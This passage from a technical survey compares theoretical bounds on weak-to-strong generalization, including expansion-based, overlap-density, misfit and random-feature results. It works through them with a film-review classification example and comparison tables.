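All of these figures assume that the student is as consistent as the true labels. Enforcing ρ ≤ μ also requires knowing roughly how large μ is, which depends on the true labels. Lang and colleagues object that Cai and colleagues' results need a "very adversarially robust" student, while students in practice correct errors without adversarial training. If the student is less consistent, ρ replaces μ in both arguments. At ρ = 0.10 and c_W = 1.5, Wei and colleagues' bound rises to 0.30 and applies only if each predicted class holds more than 40% of the data. In Cai and colleagues' argument, b alone could then be as large as 0.5, and even the direct sum exceeds 1 at a lead of 0.6.

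## The bound of Lang and colleagues: correction in proportion to expansion

The bound of Cai and colleagues does not apply if the supervisor is mostly wrong in any one group, even if the student corrects many errors elsewhere. Lang and colleagues do not need the supervisor to be mostly right in every group, because their argument averages over a whole class. It infers corrected mistakes from the examples that the student gets right, and can still prove an improvement when the student gets every example in one group wrong.

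### Expansion from good labels to bad ones

The labelled examples of one true class divide into those the supervisor labels correctly and those it mislabels. For a given student, let V be the correctly labelled examples on which the student is both right and consistent, and let v be their share of all correctly labelled examples. Good-to-bad expansion requires the neighbours of V to include at least a fraction c_L × v of the mislabelled examples. This must hold for every student that training could choose and for which v exceeds the minimum set size q. Other subsets of the data need not expand.

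In our example of 1,000 positive reviews, suppose that the two-word rule does worst on horror films:

| Group | Rule right | Rule wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Horror | 80 | 110 |
| Other genres | 720 | 90 |

Suppose also that all reviews within a group are neighbours of each other and that no paraphrase crosses between the two groups. As with the five genres, a fully consistent student must give each group a single label, which leaves four possibilities:

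| Student is right on | v | Share of the rule's mistakes reached | Ratio | d | True error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Other genres only | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Horror only | 0.10 | 0.55 | 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | – | 0.80 | 1 |

The constant is the smallest ratio, so c_L = 0.5. Students that mix labels within a group don't change the constant, because they have no consistent reviews in that group. Among the consistent students, the one that is wrong on all horror reviews disagrees least with the rule, so training should find it. Its true error is 0.19, slightly below the rule's 0.20.

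### From expansion to an error bound

A student that is right and consistent on the reviews in V also gets their mislabelled neighbours right. If u is the share of the supervisor's mistakes that the student corrects, then

u ≥ c_L × v

We can't observe v, so the next step relates u to the student's accuracy on the whole class. For a fully consistent student, that accuracy is (1 − α)v + αu. Since v is at most u/c_L, the accuracy is at most u × [(1 − α)/c_L + α]. Turning this round gives

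u ≥ c′ × accuracy, with c′ = c_L/(1 − α + c_Lα)

Like c_L, the new constant c′ multiplies the student's accuracy, but on all labelled examples of the class rather than only the correctly labelled ones. In the horror example, c′ is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. The student that is wrong on horror has an accuracy of 0.81, so the product is 0.45, which is exactly the share of mistakes that student corrects.

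If the student is inconsistent on a share ρ of the examples, only the right answers on consistent examples are sure to count. These make up at least 1 − err − ρ of the class, so u ≥ c′(1 − err − ρ). The corrected mass κ is αu, and we already know that the error is at most d + α − 2κ. Therefore

err ≤ d + α − 2c′α(1 − err − ρ)

The error appears on both sides because a more accurate student has more correct answers to spread to the supervisor's mistakes. Solving for it gives Theorem B.1 of Lang and colleagues:

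err(student) ≤ [d − α(2c′ − 1) + 2c′αρ]/(1 − 2c′α)

For the student that loses horror, d is 0.17, ρ is 0 and 2c′α is 0.222. The bound is 0.148/0.778 = 0.19, which is exactly the student's true error. Because this student reaches the bound, no theorem that uses only these constants could give a lower one.

When c_L = 0, c′ is also 0, and the bound is d + α, as given by the triangle inequality. When c_L = 1, c′ is 1, and a consistent student's error is at most (d − α)/(1 − 2α), the formula for independent views. The bound falls steadily as c_L rises from 0 to 1.

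The theorem also has a precondition, because expansion applies only if v is larger than q. The student may disagree with the supervisor or be inconsistent on at most 1 − q − α of the labelled examples. To see why this is enough, note that a correctly labelled review drops out of V only if the student disagrees with its label or is inconsistent on it. Even if all such exceptions fall on correctly labelled reviews, they make up at most (1 − q − α)/(1 − α) of them. So v is at least q/(1 − α), which is above q whenever q is positive. If q is 0, there is nothing to prove, since an empty V guarantees no corrections anyway. (The published proof multiplies by 1 − α at this step where it should divide, but the theorem survives the repair.)

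The precondition is mild. At α = 0.2 and q = 0.1, it allows disagreement and inconsistency on up to 70% of the examples. It mainly excludes students that disagree with most of the supervisor's labels, such as one that labels every positive review negative.

Lang and colleagues also let us split a class into parts and apply the theorem to each part with its own constants. For the 810 reviews outside horror, c_L is 1 and d equals α, so the bound is 0. For horror, the rule is wrong on 58% of the reviews, and the theorem requires an error rate below one half, so we have to count all 190 reviews as possible mistakes. The total bound is again 0.19, but we now also know that any mistakes are in the horror reviews.

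### How much expansion an improvement takes

The bound is below the supervisor's error rate when

d < 2c′α(1 − α − ρ)

This is the earlier requirement that the guaranteed corrected mass exceed d/2. If the student is exactly as accurate as its supervisor, that mass is c′α(1 − α − ρ).

In the example, the limit on d is 0.178. The student that loses horror has d = 0.17, so the theorem proves that it improves on the rule, though it closes only 5% of the gap. The perfect student has d = 0.20, which exceeds the limit, so the theorem does not prove that it improves on the rule. Its bound is 0.229, because a much worse student could have the same disagreement on data with the same constants.

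This is a problem because a perfect student always has d = α. The theorem can show that such a student beats the supervisor only if c_L exceeds (1 − α)/(2 − 3α), even with full consistency. This threshold rises from one half for a nearly perfect supervisor to 0.57 at α = 0.2, and approaches 1 as α approaches one half. On the IMDb reviews, the rule's error rates are 0.11 for negative reviews and 0.33 for positive ones, which give thresholds of 0.53 and 0.66. The measured constants were about 0.85 and 0.50, so only the negative reviews meet the condition.

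A student with a lower d gets a better guarantee, but expansion also limits how low d can go. A consistent student spoils a share 1 − v of the correctly labelled examples and corrects at least c_L × v of the others, so

d ≥ (1 − α)(1 − v) + c_Lαv

The right-hand side is smallest when v is 1, where it equals c_Lα. A consistent student with this much disagreement has spoiled no correct labels, and its error bound is α(1 − c_L). The guaranteed share of the gap closed is then c_L, so expansion of 0.5 can guarantee closing at most half the gap. Each further percentage point of disagreement raises the bound by 1/(1 − 2c′α) percentage points, about 1.3 in the example.

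The table shows how the bound depends on c_L for a fully consistent student at α = 0.2. Its last column gives the simplified version of the theorem.

| c_L | c′ | Lowest possible d | Bound at lowest d | Bound at d = 0.20 | Simplified bound at d = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.325 |
| 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.229 | 0.25 |
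| 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.123 | 0.175 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

At moderate expansion, the guarantee depends heavily on the disagreement d. With c_L = 0.75, a student with the lowest possible d is guaranteed to close three quarters of the gap, while a student with d = α is guaranteed to close only 38%, even though it may well be the better of the two.

### The simplified theorem

In their main text, Lang and colleagues present a version that is easier to read, Theorem 4.1:

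err(student) ≤ d + α(1 − 3c_L/2) + ρ × 2α/(1 − 2α)

It looks like the triangle inequality with a discount on α. The discount comes from a more general result, Corollary B.1, in which the middle term is α(1 − 2c_LΔ) and Δ is a number we can choose, provided that

d ≤ c_LαΔ + (1 − α)(1 − Δ)

Theorem 4.1 sets Δ to 3/4. The only stated reason is that this value was small enough for the condition to hold in the paper's experiments.

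For a consistent student, v is at least Δ. The condition has the same form as the lower limit on d from the previous section, with Δ in place of v, so if v were below Δ, the student would have to disagree with the supervisor more than the condition allows. Setting Δ to 3/4 therefore assumes that the student is right on at least three quarters of the correctly labelled examples. Such a student corrects at least 3/4 × c_L of the supervisor's mistakes, and inserting this into d + α − 2κ gives the simplified bound.

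The full theorem instead uses the lowest value of v compatible with the measured d. For a consistent student, this is (1 − α − d)/(1 − α − c_Lα). In the horror example it is 0.9, and replacing it with 0.75 raises the bound from 0.19 to 0.22, which is too high to prove the student's small improvement.

Simplifying the bound loosens it more as expansion grows. With independent views and d = α, the student makes no mistakes, but the simplified bound is still α/2. Lang and colleagues note that choosing Δ = 1 in this case brings the bound back to 0. At the lowest possible disagreement, the simplified version guarantees that the student closes only c_L/2 of the gap, half of what the full version guarantees.

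At d = α, the simplified bound is below α only if c_L exceeds two thirds, whatever the supervisor's error rate. For a supervisor with α = 0.11, the full theorem's threshold is only 0.53. The two thresholds meet at α = 1/3, and above that the simplified theorem's precondition requires a c_L higher than two thirds. The precondition is that the student disagrees with the supervisor or is inconsistent on at most (1 − α + 3c_Lα)/4 of the examples. At α = 0.4 and d = α, this means a c_L of at least 0.83, compared with 0.75 for the full theorem.

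The simplified bound also increases more with inconsistency. At α = 0.2 and c_L = 0.5, each point of ρ adds 0.67 points to the simplified bound and 0.29 to the full one. The full formula needs no additional measurements, so there is little reason to use the simplified one for calculation.

### Students that are consistent only on average

So far, a review counts as inconsistent if even one of its paraphrases gets a different label. Ordinary students can easily fail this strict test. Suppose each review has 50 equally likely paraphrases, and each paraphrase has an independent 2% chance of getting a different label from the review. Then 64% of reviews have at least one such paraphrase, so ρ is 0.64 even though the student's labels rarely change.

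Lang and colleagues therefore count a review as consistent if at most a share η of its neighbours, weighted by probability, get a different label. With η = 0.1 in the example just given, a review can have up to five such neighbours, and only about 0.05% of reviews have more. Every review could then have a paraphrase that fools the student and still count as consistent, whereas the strict definition would count them all as inconsistent.

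It is also possible to bound ρ without examining reviews one by one. Let γ be the chance that a random labelled review and a random neighbour of it get different labels. Each review that fails the relaxed test contributes more than η to this average, so by Markov's inequality

ρ ≤ γ/η

For γ = 0.02 and η = 0.1, the limit is 0.2, so a student that gives 98% of neighbours the same label as the original may still count as inconsistent on a fifth of the reviews.

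At α = 0.2 and c_L = 0.5, this adds 0.057 to the full bound and 0.133 to the simplified one. The expansion needed to prove an improvement at d = α rises from 0.57 to 0.80. The increase in the bound is larger for a worse supervisor. At α = 0.33, the simplified bound rises by 0.39, which is more than α itself.

Markov's inequality gives a limit that holds even in the least favourable arrangement, in which a fifth of the reviews each have just over 10% exceptions and the rest have none. When exceptions are scattered at random, as with the 50 paraphrases, the true ρ is hundreds of times smaller than this limit. It is therefore better to estimate ρ directly if we can sample enough neighbours of each review.

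Permitting exceptions also requires a stronger expansion condition. A student that is consistent on 90% of the neighbours of V could place all its exceptions on the mislabelled ones, and it would then correct nothing. To rule this out, the theorem weights each pair of neighbours by the product of their probabilities and requires good-to-bad expansion to hold even after removing any neighbours that together carry up to a share η of the weight attached to V. The neighbours to which the student gives the same label carry at least the remaining 1 − η, so they still include c_L × v of the supervisor's mistakes, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

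This requirement can substantially reduce expansion even when the data are as well connected as possible. Suppose all 1,000 labelled positive reviews are neighbours of each other, so ordinary expansion is 1. The 200 mislabelled reviews carry 20% of the weight, so removing 10% of the weight can cut off half of them. At η = 0.1, c_L is therefore only 0.5.

Now suppose a student is wrong on 10 of these reviews, 5 that the rule labels correctly and 5 that it doesn't. The student's d is 0.2, its γ is about 0.02, and its true error is 0.01. With η = 0.1 and Markov's limit on ρ, the full bound is 0.286. A smaller η improves c_L but worsens the limit on ρ, and no choice of η brings the bound below about 0.28. Most of this comes from using Markov's inequality to limit ρ. Each review that the student gets right has only 1% exceptions, so we could set η to 0.01 and measure ρ directly, which gives ρ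 = 0.01. Then c_L is 0.95 and the bound falls to 0.03.

Unlabelled reviews also cause a problem, because the definition counts weight to all neighbours, including those without a supervisor label. The two-word rule labels only 6% of the IMDb reviews. If 1% of the weight goes to mislabelled reviews, any η of 0.01 or more lets us remove all of them, which leaves no expansion. With η below 0.01 and γ = 0.02, Markov's limit on ρ is above 2 and therefore uninformative. One solution is to count only labelled reviews as neighbours, since the theorem holds for any symmetric definition of the neighbourhood. The student's consistency and the data's expansion must then both refer to these restricted neighbourhoods.

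### Student classes that contain a copy of the supervisor

The NeurIPS 2024 version of Lang and colleagues' paper includes a result about the student's capacity. According to Proposition 4.1, the expansion condition fails if the class of possible students contains one that reproduces the supervisor's labels exactly.

Suppose that 300 of the 800 correctly labelled reviews have a mislabelled neighbour. A copy of the rule labels these 300 correctly and their mislabelled neighbours incorrectly, so it is inconsistent on all 300. It also labels the other 500 correctly and may be consistent on them, but none of them has a mislabelled neighbour. The copy's V therefore has no neighbours among the rule's mistakes, so the class has no positive c_L.

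The proof assumes that the reviews in V make up a larger share than q. This can fail if almost every correctly labelled review has a mislabelled neighbour. In the horror example all of them do, so V is empty for a copy, and c_L stays at 0.5 even if the class contains the copy. But such a copy is inconsistent on too many examples to meet the theorem's precondition. The bound therefore never applies to an exact copy, though having one in the class doesn't always rule out expansion.

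Read literally, the proposition excludes many models people might want to train. A bag-of-words student can copy the two-word rule, and a large neural network can probably reproduce the labels of a much weaker one. The condition applies to the whole class, so it fails even if training would never select the copy, for instance because the objective penalises large weights.

The proof of the error bound is less demanding, because it uses expansion only for the set V of the student we trained. We can therefore shrink the class to the students that a given training procedure could produce from some sample. Lang and colleagues do this when they estimate expansion, by retraining the student on random subsets of the data and taking the lowest constant they find. The theorem can then cover a powerful model, but it no longer explains why training avoids the copy. In knowledge distillation, one model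 learns to imitate another, and Lang and colleagues point to evidence that students often fail to match their teachers exactly even when they have the capacity to do so, possibly because optimisation is difficult.

A richer class of students has two opposite effects on the bound. It adds sets that must expand, so c_L can only stay the same or fall. It also adds ways to fit the supervisor's labels, so d may fall too. The invented values below, for fully consistent students at α = 0.2, show how a class of intermediate richness can give the best bound.

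| Class of students | c_L | d | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | 0.9 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Intermediate | 0.7 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Rich | 0.3 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

The restricted students expand well but fit the labels poorly, while the rich ones fit the labels best but expand so little that low disagreement may mean they have kept most of the supervisor's mistakes. The theorem does not determine the best balance between expansion and fit for a given task. Lang and colleagues consider this flexibility an advantage, because in benchmark experiments on weak supervision, richer students do better on some problems and more restricted ones on others.

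## Weak-to-strong bounds that use another quantity in place of expansion

Expansion constants are hard to measure, and the bounds that use them also require a consistent student. Other theorems about weak supervision are based on a different quantity. The simplest uses only the supervisor's error rate α, and its failure shows what the others must add.

This is the bound of Fu and colleagues, which was 4α(1 − α) on labelled reviews in the two-word example. If the rule also labels equal shares of both classes, the bound over all reviews is

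err(student) ≤ P(labelled) × 4α(1 − α) + P(unlabelled)

according to Lang and colleagues. The factor 4(1 − α) is above 1 for every α below 3/4, so on labelled reviews the bound is always higher than the supervisor's own error rate. For α below one half it is between two and four times as high. The second term counts every unlabelled review as a mistake. Since the rule labels only 6% of the IMDb reviews, the bound is at least 0.94 there even if the rule makes no errors, while guessing on the unlabelled reviews would cost only 0.47.

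A sharper proof could not reduce the first term, because the bound also covers a bag-of-words student that copies the rule exactly. Any valid bound that depends only on α must therefore be at least α. To guarantee that the student corrects the rule's errors, a theorem needs some quantity that distinguishes the student from a copy of the rule.

### Overlap density

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024) use a property of the data, overlap density, in place of expansion. Overlap density is the share of examples that contain both an easy pattern, which the supervisor can use, and a hard pattern, which only the student can use. For example, a film review might contain the word "incredible" and also describe the ending in a way that only a capable model recognises as praise. The supervisor labels this review correctly because of the word.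 A student trained on that label can learn what the description means, and then classify reviews that have a similar description but no keyword.

Their theorem bounds the student's error on examples of one class that have only the hard pattern. Write α_h for the supervisor's error rate on these hard-only examples and d_h for the student's disagreement with the supervisor there. Write d_o and ρ_o for the student's disagreement and inconsistent share on the overlap examples that the supervisor labels correctly. Then

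err(student on hard-only) ≤ d_h + α_h − 2c_Lα_h(1 − d_o − ρ_o)

The constant c_L is the between-set expansion constant of Lang and colleagues. The theorem assumes good-to-bad expansion, from correctly labelled overlap examples to mislabelled hard-only ones. As is usual for these bounds, it also requires that the student disagrees with the supervisor or is inconsistent on at most 1 − q − α_o of the overlap examples, where α_o is the supervisor's error rate on them. The formula is again d + α − 2κ, and expansion gives the lower limit on the corrected mass κ. Shin and colleagues write that the result largely follows from the earlier framework.

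The overlap density does not appear in the bound. Every term is a share within one region, so doubling the number of overlap examples doesn't change the bound unless it also changes c_L or the student's behaviour. The paper's abstract describes the benefit as a function of the overlap density, but the theorem doesn't establish this. The connection comes from an informal argument that the student can learn hard patterns only from overlap examples, so their number, rather than the size of the whole dataset, determines how well it learns them.

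The bound does have one advantage over the general theorem of Lang and colleagues. A perfect student has d_h = α_h and d_o = 0, so its bound is 2α_h(1 − c_L), which is below α_h whenever c_L exceeds one half. At an error rate of 0.45, the general theorem requires a c_L of 0.85 to prove that a perfect student improves. The difference comes from d_o, which directly measures how often the student is right on the examples from which corrections spread, whereas with the general theorem we have to infer this from the overall disagreement. Measuring d_o requires true labels, though, because we have to know which overlap examples the supervisor got right.

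Shin and colleagues detected overlap examples with an algorithm and varied the share of these examples in the training data from 0 to 100%. They used 19 datasets with language models and nine from a weak-supervision benchmark. Students generally improved as the share rose, but some did worse than their supervisors when there were too few overlap examples. On synthetic data, most of the gain came on hard-only examples, as expected from the theorem. These results are decent evidence for the mechanism, but they do not test the bound, which depends on a constant that Shin and colleagues did not measure.

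### Misfit: disagreement with the opposite sign

A second line of work does without neighbourhoods altogether. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study students that predict a number instead of a class, and measure error by the average squared difference. The misfit is the squared error of the student against the supervisor's labels. It plays the role that d plays for class labels, and like d it can be measured without true labels. Their Theorem 1 is

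loss(student) ≤ loss(supervisor) − misfit

so the student improves by at least its misfit. In the expansion bounds, more disagreement makes the guarantee worse. Here it makes the guarantee better.

The theorem requires the student to be chosen from a convex set of functions, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in the set. The set must contain the true function, and the student must be the member of the set with the smallest misfit. The theorem places no condition on the supervisor. Pretrained models are often adapted by training only the last linear layer, and the resulting set of functions is convex.

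The proof is geometric and treats the supervisor as a point outside a convex region, the truth as a point inside it, and the student as the point of the region closest to the supervisor. Because the region is convex, a small step from the student towards the truth stays inside it. This step can't lead closer to the supervisor, because the student is already the closest point. The angle at the student between the directions to the truth and to the supervisor is therefore at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from supervisor to truth is then at least the sum of the other two squared distances. If the region is a linear space, we can also step away from the truth, so the angle is exactly 90 degrees and the gain equals the misfit.

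The horror example, in which every review is truly positive, shows what the theorem does and does not guarantee. Positive labels are coded as 1 and negative labels as 0, and the student must give all reviews in a group the same score. If the student can give any score, the set of possible students is convex, and the best fit to the rule's labels is the average label in each group. If the student can give only 0 or 1, the set is not convex, and the best fit is the majority label in each group.

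| | The rule | Student with free scores | Student with scores 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for horror | 80 ones, 110 zeros | 0.42 | 0 |
| Score for other genres | 720 ones, 90 zeros | 0.89 | 1 |
| Squared error | 0.20 | 0.074 | 0.19 |
| Misfit | – | 0.126 | 0.17 |
| Share mislabelled after rounding | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

For the student with free scores, the squared error of 0.074 and the misfit of 0.126 add up to the weak labels' error of 0.20, as the theorem requires. This student closes 63% of the gap in squared error. But when we round its scores to get labels, it mislabels every horror review and closes only 5% of the gap in error rate. The inequality fails for the student limited to 0 and 1, whose misfit of 0.17 exceeds its gain of 0.01.

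Error rates have no general counterpart to the misfit theorem because the student can spoil labels that the supervisor got right. With two classes, if the student corrects a fraction κ of the examples and spoils a fraction σ, the gain in error rate is κ − σ and the disagreement d is κ + σ. The gain can match the disagreement only if σ is zero. Expansion bounds limit how much of d consists of spoiled examples. Under squared loss, convexity and a representable truth limit the harm instead, by ensuring that the student gains more on the reviews that the supervisor got wrong than it loses on those the supervisor got right.

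A large misfit guarantees a large gain only if the student cannot fit the labels any better. A badly trained student also has a large misfit, but the theorem does not apply to it because it is not the closest point. A student whose set of functions includes the supervisor becomes a copy of it, with a misfit of 0. The theorem correctly guarantees no gain in this case, so it does not have to exclude it.

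### What the misfit bound costs in practice

A real student can rarely represent the truth exactly, and it trains on a finite sample. For this case, Charikar and colleagues prove a second theorem with slack terms. Let ε be the squared error of the best student in the set, n the number of weakly labelled examples, C a measure of how complex the set is, and δ the permitted chance that the guarantee fails. If all outputs are bounded, then the right-hand side grows by

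O(√ε) + O((C/n)^(1/4)) + O((log(1/δ)/n)^(1/4))

The theorem does not give the constants inside the O terms, so we can't compute a numerical guarantee from it. If the constant in the first term were 1, an ε of 0.016 would cancel the gain of 0.126 in the horror example. Halving the sampling terms takes 16 times as many examples.

Charikar and colleagues found that the gain closely matched the misfit in experiments on synthetic and real data. They suggest choosing the supervisor whose loss minus the misfit is smallest, since this difference is the upper limit on the student's loss. The misfit alone would be a poor guide, because a very inaccurate supervisor can produce a large misfit and still leave the student with a large error.

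### From squared error to classification

Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, a loss that is higher when the model gives the right answer less probability. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the misfit theorem to this loss. The geometric argument works for any Bregman divergence, a family of measures of difference that includes both squared distance and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between probabilities. Cross-entropy is the KL divergence plus a term that doesn't depend on the model. If the set is convex and the truth is representable, the student's cross-entropy is again at most the supervisor's minus the misfit, which is now a KL divergence.

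Ordinary training minimises the KL divergence from the supervisor's probabilities to the student's, but the theorem requires a student that minimises the divergence from its own probabilities to the supervisor's. The order matters because KL divergence is not symmetric. If a student must give the same probability to every example in a group, ordinary training sets that probability to the average of the supervisor's probabilities, while the reversed version sets its log-odds to the average of the supervisor's log-odds.

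Suppose the supervisor gives the label it predicts a probability of 0.9. On the horror reviews, the reversed student then predicts "positive" with a probability of 0.41. Its cross-entropy is 0.88, down from the supervisor's 1.38, and this reduction equals the misfit, but the number of wrong labels rises from 110 to 190. Ordinary training would give a probability of 0.44 and a cross-entropy of 0.83, slightly better than the training the theorem covers. Mulgund and Pabbaraju state that their theory guarantees no relationship between accuracy and misfit, though they expect the two to move together in practice.

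Convexity is also harder to obtain. If the student is a logistic regression on a fixed representation, the average of two students is generally not another logistic regression. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore train a weighted average of k such classifiers. This adds a slack term of order 1/√k with two classes, or √(number of classes/k) with more, provided the predictions stay sufficiently far from 0 and 1. With k = 100, as in their experiments, the square root is about 3.2 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which is too large to guarantee much. ImageNet was also the only dataset where the difference between misfit and gain did not shrink steadily as k grew.

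In Mulgund and Pabbaraju's tests on four text datasets, with GPT-2 supervising larger models of the same family, the student always had a lower loss than its supervisor. Larger students had larger misfits and lower losses. But the misfit was consistently larger than the gain, whereas under the theorem without slack it should be at most as large. The theorem assumes that the student can represent the truth, and they attribute much of the discrepancy to the failure of this assumption, since even students trained on true labels had a substantial loss. When they measured all losses against the predictions of the best such student instead of the true labels, gain and misfit matched much better, which supports their explanation. The misfit therefore tracked progress towards the best the student could do, and reading it as progress towards the truth would overestimate the improvement.

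Without the convexity assumption, little of the guarantee remains. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives a misfit inequality that holds for any two models but includes a residual term. The inequality averages the misfit over independent draws of the two models, and this average stays positive even when both come from the same distribution. In that case their expected losses are equal, so the gain is zero and the residual must be at least as large as the misfit. The inequality can therefore prove an improvement only when the residual is known to be smaller than the misfit.

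### A student that stops before it copies

The misfit theorem guarantees no improvement when the student can represent its supervisor exactly, because the closest fit is then a copy. Such a student can still improve on its supervisor if it stops training early. Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) analyse this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, for two-layer networks with a random, fixed first layer and trained output weights. The supervisor is as good as its width allows. The student differs only in being wider, and it trains on the supervisor's outputs.

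Let L be the supervisor's squared error as a share of the size of the target, so that always predicting zero gives L = 1. With the right stopping time, the student's error is of order L^1.49 for ReLU networks and L² for linear networks, up to logarithmic factors. The ReLU result depends on an assumption about the random features. Medvedev and colleagues also prove that the student's error in these models cannot fall below the order of L², whereas the expansion theorems give only upper bounds on the error.

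Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, close the gap between the exponents 1.49 and 2 for targets that consist of a single spherical harmonic, the equivalent of a pure tone on a sphere. For these targets, with data on a high-dimensional sphere, the error of ReLU students reaches the order of L². They prove this for explicit formulas they derive, which should match the errors of large random networks. They assume that the formulas apply to actual ReLU networks, and their simulations support this.

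Ignoring constants and logarithms, the two exponents give:

| Supervisor's error L | L^1.49 | Share of the gap closed | L² | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.032 | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.0001 | 0.99 |

A student can close a larger share of the gap when its supervisor is better. At the quadratic limit this share is 1 − L, so a student whose supervisor is barely better than predicting zero can close almost none of the gap.

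The formulas of Oliveira and Paquette also show where the square comes from. For a pure target and a supervisor with L = 0.2, the supervisor's output contains the target at 80% of its true strength on average, and the missing 20% contributes 0.2² = 0.04 to the supervisor's squared error. The other 0.16 comes from spurious components that depend on the supervisor's particular random features. The student learns different components at different speeds. If it stops after it has learned the target component but before it has learned many of the spurious ones, its error is close to 0.04. The error can't go lower, because gradient training from zero raises a component at most to its strength in the supervisor's output.

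The same calculation applies to the student with free scores on the horror reviews. The rule was wrong on 58% of them, the student gave each a score of 0.42 instead of 1, and its squared error was 0.58². In both cases the gain equals the misfit. Early stopping has the same effect here as restricting the student to multiples of the target component, even though its network could represent much more.

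The improvement depends on when training stops, because a student trained for long enough ends up with exactly the supervisor's error, and one stopped immediately has learned nothing. The stopping time in the theorem depends on the target's harmonic degree and on L, neither of which can be determined from the weak labels. Oliveira and Paquette give examples of targets with several degrees where one component needs more training than is good for another, which makes the improvement smaller than quadratic. They still prove that if the supervisor is wide enough to learn every component, the student's error is smaller than the supervisor's by a factor that is a power of the dimension.

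Oliveira and Paquette describe two other results from 2026 that also concern squared error and regularisation. Moniri and Hassani show that a student in linear ridge regression can surpass its supervisor through better regularisation, and Wu and colleagues show that weak-to-strong training can improve how the error of random-feature regression scales.

### Does the quadratic limit hold elsewhere?

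Oliveira and Paquette's version of the limit holds in their formulas for any activation function, data distribution, target and stopping time. But it relies on a supervisor trained to be as accurate as its width permits, so that its output is on average a weakened version of the target. It also relies on a student that can only weaken that output further.

Neither has to be true in other settings, even under squared error. Suppose a supervisor scores half the reviews in a group 0.2 too high and the other half 0.2 too low, and the student must give the group a single score. The student's best fit is the average, which has an error of 0, while L² would be positive. The conditions of Charikar and colleagues allow this, so the limit does not apply to their students in general.

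In classification, a student can also predict the correct label when its scores are inexact, since a score of 0.8 for a positive example rounds to "positive". For example, the co-training student with unlimited data makes no errors.

Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable weak-to-strong generalization via benign overfitting*, extend this to supervisors whose labels approach random guessing in the limit they study. Their inputs are Gaussian and vary more in some directions than in others, and the student has more parameters than training examples. They prove that the student generalises in one regime and ends up guessing at random in another. The supervisor's error rate approaches one half in both regimes, so we cannot use it to determine which one a student is in.

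Lang and colleagues' bound could show that a perfect student improves on such a supervisor only if c_L were close to 1. Wu and Sahai avoid this requirement by specifying the whole distribution of the inputs.

Their setting also shows why it matters whether we measure disagreement on training examples or new ones. In benign overfitting, a student fits every training label, including the wrong ones, and still predicts well on new examples. Its disagreement with the supervisor on the training set is therefore 0, which looks like perfect copying. On new examples, a successful student is nearly always right while the supervisor is right only about half the time, so they disagree on about half.

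## How the bounds compare and how much of the gap they guarantee

Unlike Wu and Sahai's result, the expansion theorems leave most of the input distribution unspecified, so in principle they apply to a much wider range of data, though each has its own conditions. To compare them, we need two formulas mentioned only briefly so far, the pseudolabel theorem of Wei and colleagues and a variant of it that Lang and colleagues derived.

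### The pseudolabel theorem and its variant

Wei and colleagues start with a bound that holds for any student, whatever its training. If small sets of each class grow by the factor c_W, then

err(student) ≤ (c_W + 1)/(c_W − 1) × d + 2c_W/(c_W − 1) × ρ − α

Training then means making the right-hand side as small as possible. The true labelling disagrees with the supervisor on exactly α of the examples and is inconsistent on less than μ of them. A student that minimises the right-hand side does at least as well, so we can insert these values:

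err(student) ≤ 2α/(c_W − 1) + 2c_Wμ/(c_W − 1)

The main term has a factor of 2 because the student can both repeat the supervisor's mistakes and get wrong examples that the supervisor labelled correctly. For a consistent student with d = α, let m be the share of examples that both get wrong. The neighbourhood of these examples makes up at least c_W × m of the data, and the supervisor can be wrong on at most α of that. If m were larger than α/(c_W − 1), the correctly labelled neighbours would outnumber the examples that both get wrong. The student would get those neighbours wrong too, which would push d above α, as with the paraphrased reviews. So m is at most α/(c_W − 1), and the share of examples that only the student gets wrong is at most m.

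When c_W = 3 and μ = 0, the bound equals α, so the theorem's requirement that c_W exceed 3 excludes exactly the range in which the bound could not show an improvement. A set cannot grow beyond its own class, so Wei and colleagues cap c_W at 1 divided by the supervisor's error rate in its worst class. If that error rate is one third, the cap is 3.

The variant by Lang and colleagues uses a between-set constant, but it runs from the supervisor's mistakes to its correct labels, the opposite direction to their own theorem. If this bad-to-good expansion is strong enough, a student with low disagreement and few inconsistencies keeps at most a share q of the supervisor's mistakes, apart from those on which it is inconsistent. Then

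err(student) ≤ d − α + 2qα + 2ρ

Here q is the minimum set size among the mistakes. The expansion constant itself appears only in the preconditions.

### The bounds side by side

In the table, c′ is c_L/(1 − α + c_Lα), as before, and the bound of Cai and colleagues is the version for a single distribution. The column "needed in advance" refers to training. To compute the value of a bound afterwards, we also need estimates of the constants and, for most of the bounds, of α, which requires true labels.

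| Bound | Main term | Slack | Preconditions | Needed in advance | No gain shown when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle inequality | d + α | none | none | nothing | always |
| Independent views | (d − α)/(1 − 2α) | none | independence within the class; α < 1/2 | nothing | d ≥ 2α(1 − α) |
| Wei and colleagues, sorting | none | max{c_W/(c_W − 1), 2} × μ | c_W > 1 for sets up to half a class; no very small classes | c_W, number of classes | slack ≥ α |
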